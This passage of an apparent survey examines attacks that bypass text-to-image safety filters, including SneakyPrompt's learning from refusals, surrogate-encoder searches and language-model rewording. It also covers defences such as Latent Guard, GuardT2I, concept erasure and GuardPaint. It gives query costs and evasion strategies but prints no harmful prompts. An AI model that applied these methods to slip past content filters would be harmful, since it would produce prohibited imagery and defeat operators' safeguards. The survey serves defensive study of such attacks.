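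| Image classifier | picture | 75% | 17.2 | 100% | 71.5% |
| Image classifier using CLIP | picture | 82% | 22.3 | 100% | 69.7% |
| DALL·E 2's own | unknown | 100% | 24.5 | 57.2% | 100% |

The first-use rate is the share of the program's finished prompts that passed the filter. The re-use rate is the share of repeat submissions that passed, counting only prompts that had already succeeded once.

The re-use rates differ by type of filter because resubmitting a prompt produces a new image for an output filter to check but leaves the text unchanged. DALL·E 2's rate of 100% therefore suggests that its decisive check was on the text, which fits what Villa and colleagues inferred two years later.

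Finding a working prompt took more queries than each later success with it. Against Stable Diffusion's own filter, finding a prompt took about 9.5 queries, and each later success took about 1.4 (1 divided by the reuse success rate of 0.694). On DALL·E 2, the figures were 24.5 and 1. If the DALL·E 2 average includes failed searches, each working prompt took about 43 queries to find.

A prompt can pass the filter without producing a prohibited picture, so Yang and colleagues checked the content separately with FID, a statistical distance between two collections of pictures. A lower score means the collections are more alike. Measured against real explicit and disturbing images, Stable Diffusion's unfiltered pictures for the 200 prompts scored 113, and pictures of cats and dogs scored 299. DALL·E 2's pictures scored 187 on first use and 243 on re-use, and the re-use score is closer to that of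 the cats and dogs. FID also rises with a change of style or a small sample, so it can't show how many of those pictures broke the rules. The re-use figure of 1 is therefore a lower limit.

Yang and colleagues report that larger filters were harder to bypass, and the text classifier, with 67 million parameters, was the hardest of the filters on Stable Diffusion. But the image classifier that used CLIP took more queries to bypass than the other image classifier, despite having about a tenth as many parameters, perhaps because CLIP's embeddings already captured much of the information it needed.

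The conference's reviewers noted that DALL·E 2 was the only closed filter in the SneakyPrompt study. By November 2023, according to MIT Technology Review's *Text-to-image AI models can be tricked into generating disturbing images* (2023), the reported prompts no longer worked on DALL·E 2, although Stable Diffusion 1.4 remained vulnerable. A new search might still have found prompts that worked on DALL·E 2, but SneakyPrompt has since failed on DALL·E 3 in a stricter test.

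### Why earlier text attacks did worse

TextFooler, TextBugger and BAE, three earlier attacks on text classifiers, make small changes to a text until the classifier labels it differently. Yang and colleagues ran all three against Stable Diffusion's own filter and against DALL·E 2.

| Attack | Average queries, Stable Diffusion | First use, Stable Diffusion | Re-use, Stable Diffusion | First use, DALL·E 2 |
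|---|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt | 9.5 | 100% | 69.4% | 57.2% |
| TextFooler | 27.6 | 99.2% | 29.0% | 0% |
| TextBugger | 41.5 | 100% | 38.7% | 1% |
| BAE | 43.3 | 93.6% | 26.9% | 0% |

The older attacks nearly always passed Stable Diffusion's filter once, but their pictures matched the original request less closely, and their prompts were much less likely to work again. These attacks were designed for systems that don't produce pictures, so they weren't built to preserve a picture's content. The hand-written prompts from Rando and colleagues' study passed Stable Diffusion's filter in 33% of repeated attempts and never passed DALL·E 2's.

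These query counts are far below the thousand or more that attacks on image classifiers needed, which is a problem for stateful detection. The average SneakyPrompt search ended before Chen and colleagues' detector would have had half the query history it needs. But successive prompts shared most of their wording, so a detector like Blacklight might have recognised the series. Yang and colleagues did not test any stateful detectors.

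### A refusal as a training signal

To the designer of a filter, a refusal is the end of a request. To SneakyPrompt it is a score, and it changes what the program tries next. An invented example shows how much a few refusals can teach. Suppose an attacker has two kinds of rewording, A and B. One of them passes 30% of the time and the other never does, but he doesn't know which is which. He tries A five times and the filter blocks every attempt. If A were the kind that sometimes works, this would happen with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17%. If A never works, it was certain. Starting from even odds, the chance that A is the useful kind has fallen to

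0.17 / (0.17 + 1) ≈ 14%

The attacker should now switch to B. He has seen no picture, no score and no explanation, only five refusals.

Yang and colleagues compared SneakyPrompt with versions that searched in simpler ways. A brute-force version, which was equally likely to pick any possible replacement, averaged 1,094 queries against Stable Diffusion's own filter, compared with 9.5 for the version that learned. Learning explains only part of that difference, because the better version also had rules for stopping early and for widening its search after repeated failures, and a network that starts from random settings can't learn much from nine answers. The keyword list took about two queries on average to bypass, which left hardly anything to learn from. Feedback probably mattered most against the harder filters, where a search took twenty queries or more.

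Other tests showed that an attacker can do much of the search without querying the target. In one variant, SneakyPrompt first compared each rewording with the original prompt and sent only promising ones to the generator. This reduced the average number of queries from 9.5 to 2.2, with a bypass rate of 96.4%, although the pictures matched the request less well. The attack also needed almost the same number of queries whether the attacker's surrogate encoder was identical to the target's (9.6) or only similar (9.5), so keeping the encoder secret protects an operator very little against this attack.

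### The defences that Yang and colleagues proposed

The first version of the SneakyPrompt paper, from May 2023, listed four possible defences. One was to check the meaning of each word separately instead of judging the whole sentence. Yang and colleagues expected this to block SneakyPrompt, but they didn't test it. It could easily make a filter refuse more harmless prompts, since many words are harmful only in some sentences.

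The SneakyPrompt paper also suggested rejecting prompts that contain words not found in a dictionary, but warned that a later attack might adapt. Its final version tested such a filter against an adapted SneakyPrompt that used only common English words. Against Stable Diffusion's own filter, the attack's average number of queries rose from 9.5 to 12.7, and its bypass rate stayed at 100%. Against the text classifier, its bypass rate fell from 78.8% to 73.6%. The dictionary check reduced the bypass rate of TextBugger, an older attack, from 100% to 36.4%, so testing against TextBugger alone would have overstated the protection against SneakyPrompt.

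The third proposal was to train filters on the prompts that attacks produce. This helps against known prompts, but the attacker can run the search again on the improved filter. The last proposal was to remove prohibited concepts from the generator. Yang and colleagues doubted that the removal would be complete, because people can describe a thing without naming it. They also argued that their attack would apply to such a generator unchanged, since it needs only the response, regardless of where the safeguard is.

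### Withholding the signal

With any of those defences in place, the attacker can still learn from the filter's answers. An operator could try to make the answers less informative or give fewer of them.

With silent blocking, the service returns a milder picture without notifying the user of the change. The Decoder described ChatGPT's rewriting of prompts for DALL·E 3 as a form of stealth moderation. Silent blocking hides the reason for a failure, but SneakyPrompt would still give a bland picture a low score, so its search could continue with a less precise signal. The response time can also reveal that the filter intervened, because, as Villa and colleagues showed, a filter's decision affects how long the service takes to answer. An honest user whose harmless request triggered the filter doesn't know that there is anything to appeal, and may spend hours rewording a prompt that was already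 clear.

The operator could mislead the search with random errors, but only by refusing acceptable requests, since it can't randomly approve prohibited ones. If the service refused 10% of acceptable requests at random, an attacker who sent every proposal twice would wrongly discard a working one only 1% of the time, assuming the refusals are independent. At worst this would double the number of queries, from about 24 to 49 on DALL·E 2. One in ten honest requests would also fail. Giving the same prompt the same answer every time would defeat simple repetition, but then retrying wouldn't help honest users either.

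Rate limits slow the search. With a limit of ten requests a day, a 24-query search takes three days on one account, but a designer revising a poster would also use up the ten requests in a morning. Limiting only refusals is fairer, although wrongful refusals are concentrated among people who work near the boundary of the content policy. Suppose the service locks an account for the day after five refusals. A customer who sends 100 ordinary requests that day, each with an independent 1% chance of being wrongly refused, has about a 0.3% chance of being locked out. For a medical illustrator who sends 20 requests, each with an independent 20% chance of being wrongly refused, the chance of a lockout is 37%.

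All these measures act on the search, so they do little against people who re-use a prompt that somebody else has already found.

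## 2023–2026: filters that read meaning and models trained not to draw

To stop a published prompt and all its variations, a service has to recognise the requested content regardless of wording. A keyword list can't do this because it checks spelling, while the generator works from the prompt's embedding. Several research groups therefore built filters that examine the embedding. Others changed the generator to avoid drawing prohibited content even when a prompt got past the filter.

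### Latent Guard: a blocklist of concepts

Liu, Khakzar and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Guard*, kept the idea of a blocklist but compared meanings instead of spellings. The operator lists prohibited concepts, such as "murder". A small network attached to the generator's own text encoder then takes each listed concept in turn:

1. It gives more weight to the parts of the prompt that relate to the concept. In "a man gets murdered", the last word matters most.
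2. It produces one embedding for the concept, h(c), and one for the prompt as weighted for that concept, h(p, c).
3. It blocks the prompt if the two are too close, that is, if

1 − cos(h(c), h(p, c)) < γ

for at least one concept c on the list. Here γ is the threshold.

To train the network, Liu and colleagues had a language model write harmful prompts around each concept and then a harmless version of each prompt, such as "a man gets kissed". Training pulled the harmful prompt towards its concept and pushed the harmless version away. The network learned from the harmless versions which part of a sentence was harmful. Without them, it did little better on synonyms than guessing.

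The resulting collection, CoPro, contains 723 concepts and 226,104 prompts. Liu and colleagues trained on 578 concepts and held out the other 145 to test whether an operator could add new concepts to the list without retraining. The table shows the share of all prompts, harmful and harmless, that each filter classified correctly. For the columns headed "attack text", an optimisation program replaced the concept with text that the encoder converts to a similar embedding.

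| Filter | Trained concepts: exact word | Synonym | Attack text | New concepts: exact word | Synonym | Attack text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 80.5% | 54.9% | 58.7% | 89.5% | 48.2% | 49.4% |
| Language model as classifier | 74.7% | 76.4% | 86.7% | 74.6% | 75.7% | 86.2% |
| Latent Guard | 86.8% | 82.8% | 82.9% | 86.7% | 82.4% | 81.9% |

The keyword list did well only when the prompt contained a listed word. The language model recognised attack text better than Latent Guard did, but it took 0.383 seconds per prompt, while Latent Guard took about a thousandth of a second.

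Latent Guard's accuracy was 86.8% on the exact-word test for trained concepts. The test used equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, 8,172 of each, so the miss rate and the false-alarm rate add up to 26.4 percentage points. Latent Guard could, for example, have missed 10% of the harmful prompts and blocked 16.4% of the harmless ones. Liu and colleagues plot the false-alarm rate as a curve across thresholds. The harmless prompts were deliberately similar to harmful ones, so the false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts is probably lower.

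Latent Guard also depends heavily on its list of concepts. On two outside collections of prompts, it classified 79.4% and 70.1% correctly with all 578 concepts, but only 54.8% and 56.1% with a tenth of them. A prompt about an unlisted concept is likely to get through unless that concept resembles a listed one.

Liu and colleagues also tried prompts from three other attacks, including SneakyPrompt, and Latent Guard classified between 80.1% and 87.0% of them correctly. These attacks were not designed to evade Latent Guard's added network. An adaptive attack would search for prompts that get past this network and still produce the prohibited picture.

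### GuardT2I: turning the embedding back into text

A filter can also translate the embedding into readable text and judge the translation, the approach that Yang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GuardT2I*, chose. Their system works as follows:

1. The generator's text encoder converts the prompt into an embedding as usual.
2. A language model with extra layers for receiving the embedding writes out the text that it represents.
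3. A word list checks this translation for explicit terms.
4. A second program measures how closely the translation matches the original prompt.

The translation of a harmless prompt should be almost the same as the original. If a prompt is disguised, its translation tends either to contain explicit language, which the word list catches, or to differ greatly from what the user typed, which the comparison catches. The operator can also read the translation to see why the filter blocked a prompt.

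Yang and colleagues trained the translator on picture captions from an unfiltered public collection. The collection had to include explicit captions, because a translator trained without them couldn't produce explicit language. The training needed no labels or examples of attacks. GuardT2I runs while the generator is working, so it adds no waiting time for ordinary users, and it can stop the generator early if it finds a problem. An earlier system, POSI, rewrites harmful prompts into safe ones. In their 2024 survey of attacks and defences, Zhang and colleagues note that POSI deals only with openly harmful prompts, whereas GuardT2I is also designed for disguised ones.

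The GuardT2I tests used six sets of harmful prompts, four from automated attacks and two from I2P, a collection of human-written prompts. The scores below are AUROC percentages, which give the chance that a filter rates a randomly chosen harmful prompt as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would score 50%.

| Harmful prompts | GuardT2I | OpenAI's moderation tool | Amazon's | Microsoft's |
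|---|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt | 97.9% | 98.5% | 97.1% | 81.9% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 98.9% | 73.0% | 97.3% | 90.7% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 99.9% | 99.4% | 98.8% | 99.4% |
| P4D | 98.4% | 95.7% | 91.5% | 81.9% |
| I2P, sexual prompts | 93.1% | 91.9% | 69.7% | 55.0% |
| I2P, all prompts | 92.6% | 84.6% | 70.5% | 54.3% |

GuardT2I's advantage is its consistency. OpenAI's tool matched or slightly beat it on some sets but did much worse on MMA-Diffusion, an attack that optimises prompts against a text encoder. All four filters scored lower on the hand-written I2P prompts than on most of the automated attacks. An indirect description in ordinary English contains fewer signs for a filter to detect than machine-generated gibberish does.

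AUROC measures how well a filter ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones, so a high AUROC doesn't guarantee a low false-alarm rate. GuardT2I's AUROC averages 96.8% over the six sets. At that level, if the scores of harmful and harmless prompts followed two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that caught 95% of the harmful prompts would also block about 17% of the harmless ones, though real scores may not follow bell curves. GuardT2I might also flag harmless prompts that its translator handles badly, perhaps because they contain rare names or foreign words.

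### SafeGuider and the attacker's conflicting aims

Yang and colleagues also tested adaptive attacks in which the attacker had full knowledge of GuardT2I. The prompts that got past it tended to produce much poorer pictures. The researchers' explanation is that the attacker's two aims conflict. The embedding must contain the prohibited meaning for the generator to draw it, but GuardT2I only accepts a prompt if its embedding translates into something harmless that resembles the prompt.

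*SafeGuider* (2025) presents a later filter and makes a similar argument. SafeGuider relies on the embedding at the marker that ends the prompt. In a CLIP text encoder, the numbers at this position reflect the whole prompt, so they offer a compact summary of its meaning. Its designers tested three adaptive attacks, using harmful prompts from the P4D collection:

- The first manipulated the control markers in the prompt, an idea borrowed from attacks on language models. It failed, and the designers attribute this to the different ways in which CLIP and language models combine the parts of a text.
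- The second adapted MMA-Diffusion to pursue both aims at once, with an adjustable balance between drawing the prohibited picture and evading the filter. Its success rate was low, because a change that helped one aim hurt the other.
- The third changed the embedding directly. This did get past SafeGuider, but no valid prompt corresponds to the altered embedding, so the result is useless against a service that accepts only text.

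These tests are demanding in one respect, because calculating how to change an embedding requires access that an outsider doesn't have. But they don't rule out a prompt that evades the filter. Some detectors for attacks on image classifiers also withstood their designers' tests, then failed when other researchers adapted the attacks. The argument from conflicting aims also assumes that the filter recognises everything in the embedding that the generator can draw. A filter trained on a limited list of concepts or captions won't, and an attacker needs only one concept that the generator can draw and the filter doesn't recognise.

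### The cost of a small false-alarm rate

The Latent Guard tests used roughly as many harmless prompts as harmful ones. Violations are rare in ordinary traffic, so false alarms matter far more there. Suppose a service receives one million requests, of which 0.1% violate its rules. Its filter detects 99% of the violations and wrongly blocks 1% of the legitimate requests.

| | Violating requests | Legitimate requests |
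|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 990 | 9,990 |
| Passed | 10 | 989,010 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 |

The filter misses only ten violations, but about ten of every eleven requests it blocks are legitimate. For even half of the blocked requests to be violations, the operator would have to reduce the false-alarm rate to about 0.1% without missing any more violations. Overall accuracy does not reveal this problem. The filter classifies 99.0% of requests correctly, but a filter that blocked nothing would be right 99.9% of the time.

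A stricter threshold would catch some of the ten remaining violations and might make attacks harder, but it would also add to the 9,990 wrongful refusals. The operator could instead run a slower second check on only the requests that the first filter flagged, perhaps using one of the reasoning models that some companies use as monitors. If the second check had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first filter's, the two together would catch 980 violations and block only about 100 legitimate requests. In practice the mistakes would overlap, since both filters may well wrongly flag the same medical illustration.

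### A filter for nudity may miss weapons

Filters' detection rates vary greatly by subject, though the example uses one rate for all violations. For *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 6,432 prompts in 14 categories of harm, based on the usage policies of seven image platforms and technology companies. They ran the prompts through Stable Diffusion 1.4 with each of four filters and with all four combined. A keyword list and a text classifier check the prompt, while a nudity detector and Q16, a general detector of inappropriate images, check the finished picture.

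The figures below are the percentages of prompts that still produced a prohibited picture, so lower is better. The generator drew two pictures for each prompt, and the prompt counted toward the percentage if at least one was prohibited and got through.

| Category | No filter | Keyword list | Text classifier | Nudity detector | Q16 | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit pornography | 97.6 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 17.2 | 83.4 | 0.0 |
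| Weapons and conflict | 84.6 | 22.2 | 11.0 | 81.6 | 36.5 | 18.1 |
| Theft and robbery | 72.7 | 5.3 | 9.0 | 68.2 | 26.3 | 0.8 |
| Company logos | 73.7 | 2.3 | 62.7 | 73.7 | 72.0 | 2.3 |
| Political figures | 91.4 | 17.8 | 30.7 | 91.2 | 75.7 | 17.7 |
| Average of all 14 | 79.0 | 11.9 | 24.7 | 66.2 | 51.0 | 9.0 |

The nudity detector reduced the success rate of pornographic prompts from 97.6% to 17.2%, but it hardly affected prompts about weapons, theft or political figures. Q16 showed nearly the opposite pattern. An operator who tested either filter on a single subject could badly misjudge how well it worked.

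The keyword list's excellent average is misleading because Zhang and colleagues built the list from the benchmark's own prompts. For most categories they took the 20 most common risky words, and for political figures, logos and cartoon characters they took every name that appeared. When they used MMA-Diffusion to replace the listed words, many prompts got past the list. The text classifier handled those prompts well, but it was vulnerable to attacks in which a language model rephrases the request more indirectly.

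The published table gives the text classifier's average as 17.0%, but its 14 category values average 24.7%, the figure used above. The classifier's 11.0% for weapons is also doubtful, because the four filters combined leave 18.1%, and adding filters shouldn't let more pictures through.

The benchmark contains only harmful prompts, so these figures don't measure over-refusal. A filter that blocked every request would get a perfect score of zero. An operator therefore can't tell from the average for all four filters whether the combination would be usable.

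The judge in these tests was a vision-language model, a program that answers questions about pictures. When Zhang and colleagues specified which prohibited elements to look for in each picture, it recognised 91.8% of the pictures that people had labelled as violations. When they gave it only a general definition of each category, it recognised 71.0% overall and 2.4% of the pictures of illegal trade. A live filter is closer to the second situation, because it has no advance information about what a particular prompt is supposed to produce.

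### Safe Latent Diffusion and concept erasure

Filters don't change what the generator can draw. Safe Latent Diffusion (2023), one of the earliest model-side safeguards, acts while the generator is drawing. At each step, it adds a third noise estimate, based on a description of the unwanted content, to the usual two. If the picture is developing towards that content, the method steers it away. Operators can change the description without retraining because the model's parameters stay the same, but the third estimate increases computation by roughly half.

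Concept erasure changes the parameters themselves. In a common version, the developer makes a copy of the model and trains it to treat a concept, c, as something to avoid. The copy's noise estimate for c should match a target that the original model supplies:

target = ε(empty) − η · (ε(c) − ε(empty))

The original model produces both noise estimates, with the concept as the prompt in ε(c), and η sets the strength of the erasure. Training minimises the squared difference between the copy's estimate and this target. The formula is close to the one that makes an ordinary picture follow its prompt, but a minus sign moves the copy away from the concept. For example, if η is 1 and one value in the original's estimate is 0.5 without a prompt and 0.7 with the concept, the copy learns to give 0.3.

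Unlike a separate filter, erasure stays in place when somebody downloads the model. But the training objective specifies only how the model should respond to c, so a different text that used to produce a similar picture may still do so. Attackers can search for such texts, and researchers built Ring-A-Bell to test how reliable concept removal is. The GuardT2I paper cites Ring-A-Bell as evidence that models with erased concepts remain vulnerable.

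Erased models can also fail without any such search. Liu and colleagues compared Latent Guard with a model from *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023) that had been trained not to draw sexual and other unsafe material. On the I2P prompts, automated detectors classified 36.5% of the original model's pictures as inappropriate, compared with 31.2% of the erased model's and 6.6% when Latent Guard filtered the prompts. On a second set of prompts, the figures were 47.1%, 32.1% and 2.9%. The scoring favours Latent Guard because each blocked prompt counted as a blank, safe picture, even if the prompt was harmless.

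### Stronger erasure and its effect on other pictures

Later methods are meant to erase more concepts or erase them more thoroughly. Zhang and colleagues tested several on T2I-RiskyPrompt, using each to suppress pornography, violence, disturbing content and illegal activity at once. The table shows the results on violence for three methods that edit a model's parameters directly. FID measures how much a method degraded ordinary pictures (lower is better), and CLIP-S measures how well those pictures match their prompts (higher is better).

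| Method | Violent prompts that still succeeded | FID | CLIP-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 74.2% | – | 30.97 |
| UCE | 37.5% | 16.60 | 29.65 |
| SPEED | 36.4% | 21.81 | 29.75 |
| RECE | 20.0% | 23.05 | 28.35 |

RECE, which was designed to erase concepts more reliably, was the most effective of the three at removing violence but also did the most damage to ordinary pictures. Even without an attack, one in five violent prompts still produced a violent image. When Zhang and colleagues applied RECE to copyrighted characters and political figures, training collapsed and the resulting model was unusable.

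A method that worked on one subject could fail on another. SPEED cut the success rate of prompts for political figures from 91.4% to 20.1%, but prompts for copyrighted characters succeeded 85.4% of the time, slightly more often than in the original model (82.6%). Political figures have names that a method can target, while a cartoon character can appear in many forms, and a collection of characters has little in common for a method to erase.

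Methods that retrain the model more extensively gave better protection, but sometimes with a large loss of quality. MACE, which erases many concepts at once, suppressed nearly every category well, but its CLIP-S fell to 25.08. Its pictures were safer partly because they followed their prompts less closely. TRCE avoided much of this loss. On copyrighted characters, 15.7% of prompts still succeeded against TRCE, and its CLIP-S was 30.40, compared with 28.1% and 23.91 for MACE. Stronger erasure therefore doesn't always bring a matching loss of quality, although no method was best in every category.

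Safe Latent Diffusion degraded ordinary pictures less, with an FID of 14.90 and a CLIP-S of 29.99. But Zhang and colleagues found that methods of this kind, which steer the generator without retraining it, protected poorly when they had to cover several categories at once.

Some developers seem to have concentrated on preventing nudity when training their models. PixArt, an open-weight generator, produced prohibited pictures for 20.8% of the explicit prompts but 92.8% of those about weapons. Zhang and colleagues also observed that more capable generators tended to be riskier, with Stable Diffusion 3 averaging 92.3% and version 1.4 averaging 79.0%. Part of that gap arises because their benchmark includes only prompts that had already produced the intended content on Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX, so those two models were almost bound to score high.

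### GuardPaint: repairing the picture while it forms

The defences so far either refuse a request or alter the generator for everyone. Dhoot, Dhiman and colleagues (2026), in *GuardPaint*, published in August 2026, propose checking the picture as it forms and repainting only the parts that break the rules. The generator's parameters stay as they were. At chosen steps, usually the last two, GuardPaint does the following:

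1. It decodes the unfinished picture, and a classifier, the auditor, looks for nudity and violence.
2. If the auditor finds neither, the generator continues as normal.
3. Otherwise the auditor marks the suspect region, and a second model, trained to paint safe replacements, produces five candidate repairs.
4. The auditor scores the candidates, and GuardPaint inserts the best one into the unfinished picture.

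Each candidate gets a score

u = max(0, S − S₀ − 0.01) · B

if it is good enough in picture quality and faithful enough to the prompt, and zero if it fails either test. S is the candidate's safety score, S₀ is the safety score of the unrepaired picture, and B is a further quality factor between 0 and 1. Suppose the unrepaired picture has a safety score of 0.20. A candidate with a safety score of 0.90 that no longer matches the prompt gets zero. Another with a safety score of 0.60 that passes both tests, with B at 0.8, gets 0.39 × 0.8 = 0.312 and wins.

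If every candidate scores zero, GuardPaint keeps the original picture. This protects harmless pictures from bad repairs, but it also lets a prohibited picture through unchanged when no repair is good enough, so a service would still need an output filter.

Dhoot and colleagues tested GuardPaint against five families of attack, none of which requires access to the generator's parameters. SneakyPrompt learns from the target's responses. MMA-Diffusion and Ring-A-Bell prepare prompts privately with CLIP as a surrogate model. In DACA a language model rewrites the request, and in the attack labelled PGJ a language model supplies concepts that guide the search for a prompt. Dhoot and colleagues report that GuardPaint lowered the success rate in every combination of attack and generator, and give these examples:

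| Generator | Attack | Success without GuardPaint | Success with GuardPaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | DACA | 8.25% | 1.94% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SneakyPrompt | 7.00% | 1.79% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | MMA-Diffusion | 5.25% | 3.92% |
| FLUX.1-dev | SneakyPrompt | 8.25% | 6.99% |
| FLUX.1-dev | MMA-Diffusion | 4.25% | 2.44% |

GuardPaint's results are strong on the oldest generator and modest on the newer ones. Dhoot and colleagues describe the MMA-Diffusion result on Stable Diffusion XL as a reduction to near zero, but three quarters of the successful attacks remained. They took the figures for the generators without GuardPaint from an existing benchmark instead of measuring them, so small differences may partly reflect different test conditions.

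GuardPaint's benefit shrinks further when an attacker makes repeated attempts. If the attempts were independent, GuardPaint would lower the chance of at least one success in ten attempts from 58% to 52% for SneakyPrompt on FLUX.1-dev. It would help much more against DACA on Stable Diffusion 1.5, lowering the chance from 58% to 18%.

GuardPaint can only repair what the auditor detects. In a separate test, the auditor correctly classified 78% of the pictures with nudity, 89% of those with violence and 97% of the safe ones. These figures may be optimistic, because another AI model supplied the labels and Dhoot and colleagues left out borderline pictures, which are the hardest to classify. The auditor also has no category for political content, theft or hateful imagery.

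The repairs are slow. On a professional graphics card, a check that leads to a repair takes about 7 to 8 seconds with the older generators and about 20 seconds with FLUX.1-dev. A check that finds nothing takes only one pass of the auditor, so most customers would notice little difference.

Dhoot and colleagues didn't test an attack aimed at the auditor, which they list as an open threat. An attacker who sees only the finished pictures would get no refusals but could still learn from the altered pictures and longer response times, as with silent blocking.

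## 2023–2026: how the number of queries needed fell

An attack on an image classifier takes hundreds or thousands of queries because the attacker learns almost everything they need from the target, whereas someone attacking an image generator can learn much of what they need elsewhere. An attacker who learns nothing from failures needs about a thousand queries on average if one in a thousand of their candidate prompts would work, but only three if one in three would. SneakyPrompt raised the share of prompts that worked during the attack by learning from each response. An attacker can also raise this share before sending any queries, using a surrogate model, a language model's ability to express a meaning in different ways, or an approach someone else has already found.

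### A surrogate model run privately

Stable Diffusion's text encoder is public, so anyone can see how it represents a prompt. Hsu, Tsai and colleagues (2023) needed only such an encoder to prepare the attack in *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?* Their program, Ring-A-Bell, searches for text that the encoder places close to a prohibited concept, without querying the generator under attack. They tested the resulting prompts on Midjourney, DALL·E 2 and two other online services. They report that the prompts raised the success rate against most concept-removal methods by more than 30%.

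The search still takes many iterations, but they run on the attacker's own computer. *Jailbreaking Safeguarded Text-to-Image Models via Large Language Models* (Jiang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, by default, Ring-A-Bell runs 3,000 iterations for each prompt and MMA-Diffusion runs 1,000. These numbers are similar to the query counts of the classifier attacks, but the provider doesn't see the iterations.

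A surrogate attack assumes that the target's filters and generator treat a prompt much as the surrogate does, but the filter often doesn't. Jiang and colleagues tested MMA-Diffusion and Ring-A-Bell on SDXL-Turbo, an open-weight generator, with a text classifier as its prompt filter. Of 300 harmful prompts, 38 passed the classifier unaltered, 8 passed after MMA-Diffusion had reworked them, and none passed after Ring-A-Bell had. Both attacks optimised the text for an encoder, which produced unreadable strings that the classifier easily flagged as suspicious.

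MMA-Diffusion's success depends heavily on the filter. Lyu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PLA*, tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.5 behind a list of forbidden words, and 77.8% of its nudity prompts produced at least one prohibited picture out of four. *Mind the Gap* put a text classifier in front of the same generator, and only 2.7% of MMA-Diffusion's prompts got past the filter at all. The two studies used different harmful prompts, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

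*Mind the Gap* attributes such failures partly to overfitting, in which a search against one surrogate exploits quirks that other filters don't share. Its attack, FGD-Jail, uses two surrogate filters of different types and ranks candidates by the higher of their two risk scores, so a prompt does well only if both filters rate it as harmless. Of its 150 prompts, 75.3% passed the text classifier, compared with 60.7% for the best earlier attack tested.

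A prompt that passes the filter can still fail to produce a prohibited picture. *Mind the Gap* gives these results for three generators with that classifier in place. A prompt counted as a success if at least one of four pictures was prohibited. Two automated classifiers, MHSC and Q16, judged the pictures separately.

| Generator | Passed the filter | Success according to MHSC | Success according to Q16 |
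|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 75.3% | 50.0% | 53.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 75.3% | 35.3% | 36.0% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 75.3% | 18.7% | 32.7% |

On Stable Diffusion XL, between a quarter and two fifths of the prompts that passed the filter produced the image the attacker wanted, depending on the judge. The attacker's surrogate models predicted the filter's response better than they predicted the generator's.

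Other research also suggests that attacks transfer best between closely related models. *On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models* (2023), which studied malfunctions rather than filters, found that inputs designed to make Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 malfunction also worked on version 2.1. Attacks rarely transferred between Stable Diffusion and Instruct-pix2pix, a picture editor with a different architecture. *Security Risk of Misalignment between Text and Image in Multi-modal Model* (2025) tested models that fill in part of a picture and found that transfer can work better in one direction than the other. Attacks prepared on Stable Diffusion worked fairly well on the Kandinsky models, which incorporate some of its components, while attacks prepared on Kandinsky 2.2 did worse on other models.

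A service can also break the resemblance by rewriting prompts, which can undo an attacker's tuning of the exact wording that an encoder receives. DALL·E 3 rewrites prompts before generating an image, and *On the Multi-modal Vulnerability of Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that this made its transfer attack harder, though it shows two successes.

Some attackers use a surrogate for only part of the information and get the rest from the target. In PLA, short for Prompt Learning Attack, the attacker uses an unfiltered model to see what the blocked picture would have looked like, then compares the target's pictures with that one. Like the score-based attacks on classifiers, PLA estimates the best direction from small changes, but it changes the settings of the program that writes the prompt rather than changing pixels. Each estimate compares a small random step with the opposite step, so it takes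 at least two queries. If the service blocks both, it returns two identical black pictures, and the attacker can't estimate a direction. Lyu and colleagues changed the method so that it could continue through such steps, which raised its success rate on Stable Diffusion XL from 58.4% to 95.4% for nudity prompts. No figure is available for the number of queries per goal.

Lyu and colleagues tested only 20 nudity prompts and 20 violence prompts on commercial services because of query limits and network delays. Six people judged the pictures, and a prompt counted as a success if any of its four pictures did. On DALL·E 3, the better of PLA's two versions succeeded 45.1% of the time for nudity and 52.0% for violence, compared with 27.0% and 51.3% for Ring-A-Bell, which doesn't use feedback from the target. The feedback therefore brought no visible benefit for violence. It may have helped for nudity,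 but with 20 prompts, a result of 45% is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 26% and 66%.

When an attacker prepares on a surrogate, the provider sees only the finished prompts. If the prompt filter blocks a quarter of them, as it did with FGD-Jail's, an attacker with twenty goals will be blocked about five times, while one with a single goal probably won't be blocked at all. Unreadable text is another clue, and the provider can spot it in a single request.

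### A language model's knowledge of wording

Language models can express the same meaning in many readable ways. An attacker who uses one to reword prompts assumes that some wording will pass the filter and still produce the intended image.

Jiang and colleagues measured how often general knowledge of language is enough to get a harmful prompt past a filter. In the untuned version of their PromptTune attack, the open-weight language model Mistral-7B rewrites a harmful prompt once, without access to the target. In the tuned version, the model first trains on the target's responses to earlier rewrites. The table shows the share of prompts that passed each filter, as a range over three sets of 100 prompts.

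| Filter on SDXL-Turbo | Original prompt | Untuned PromptTune | Tuned PromptTune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 9–46% | 70–91% | 97–100% |
| Text classifier | 10–15% | 23–29% | 70–83% |
| Image classifier | 18–53% | 59–75% | 66–85% |

General knowledge, without information about the particular target, was nearly enough to defeat the keyword list. Against the text classifier, it roughly doubled the pass rate, but three quarters of the prompts still failed. Most of the attack's success against the classifier came from information about the target.

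That information was expensive. The training used 66,000 harmful prompts with two rewrites of each, which makes at least 132,000 queries, about as many as 20,000 SneakyPrompt searches against the same classifier. Let D be this discovery cost, R the reuse cost (the queries per success afterwards) and N the number of successes. The average is then

D/N + R

With D at 132,000 and R at 1, a thousand successes take an average of 133 queries each, and a hundred thousand take about 2.3 each. The real averages would be somewhat higher because some prompts fail. PromptTune needs only one query per new prompt once someone has trained it, but a hosted service would probably notice 132,000 requests for prohibited pictures. An attacker could instead train on a private copy of a similar system, as Jiang and colleagues in effect did, but the attack would then depend on how closely that copy resembles the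 target.

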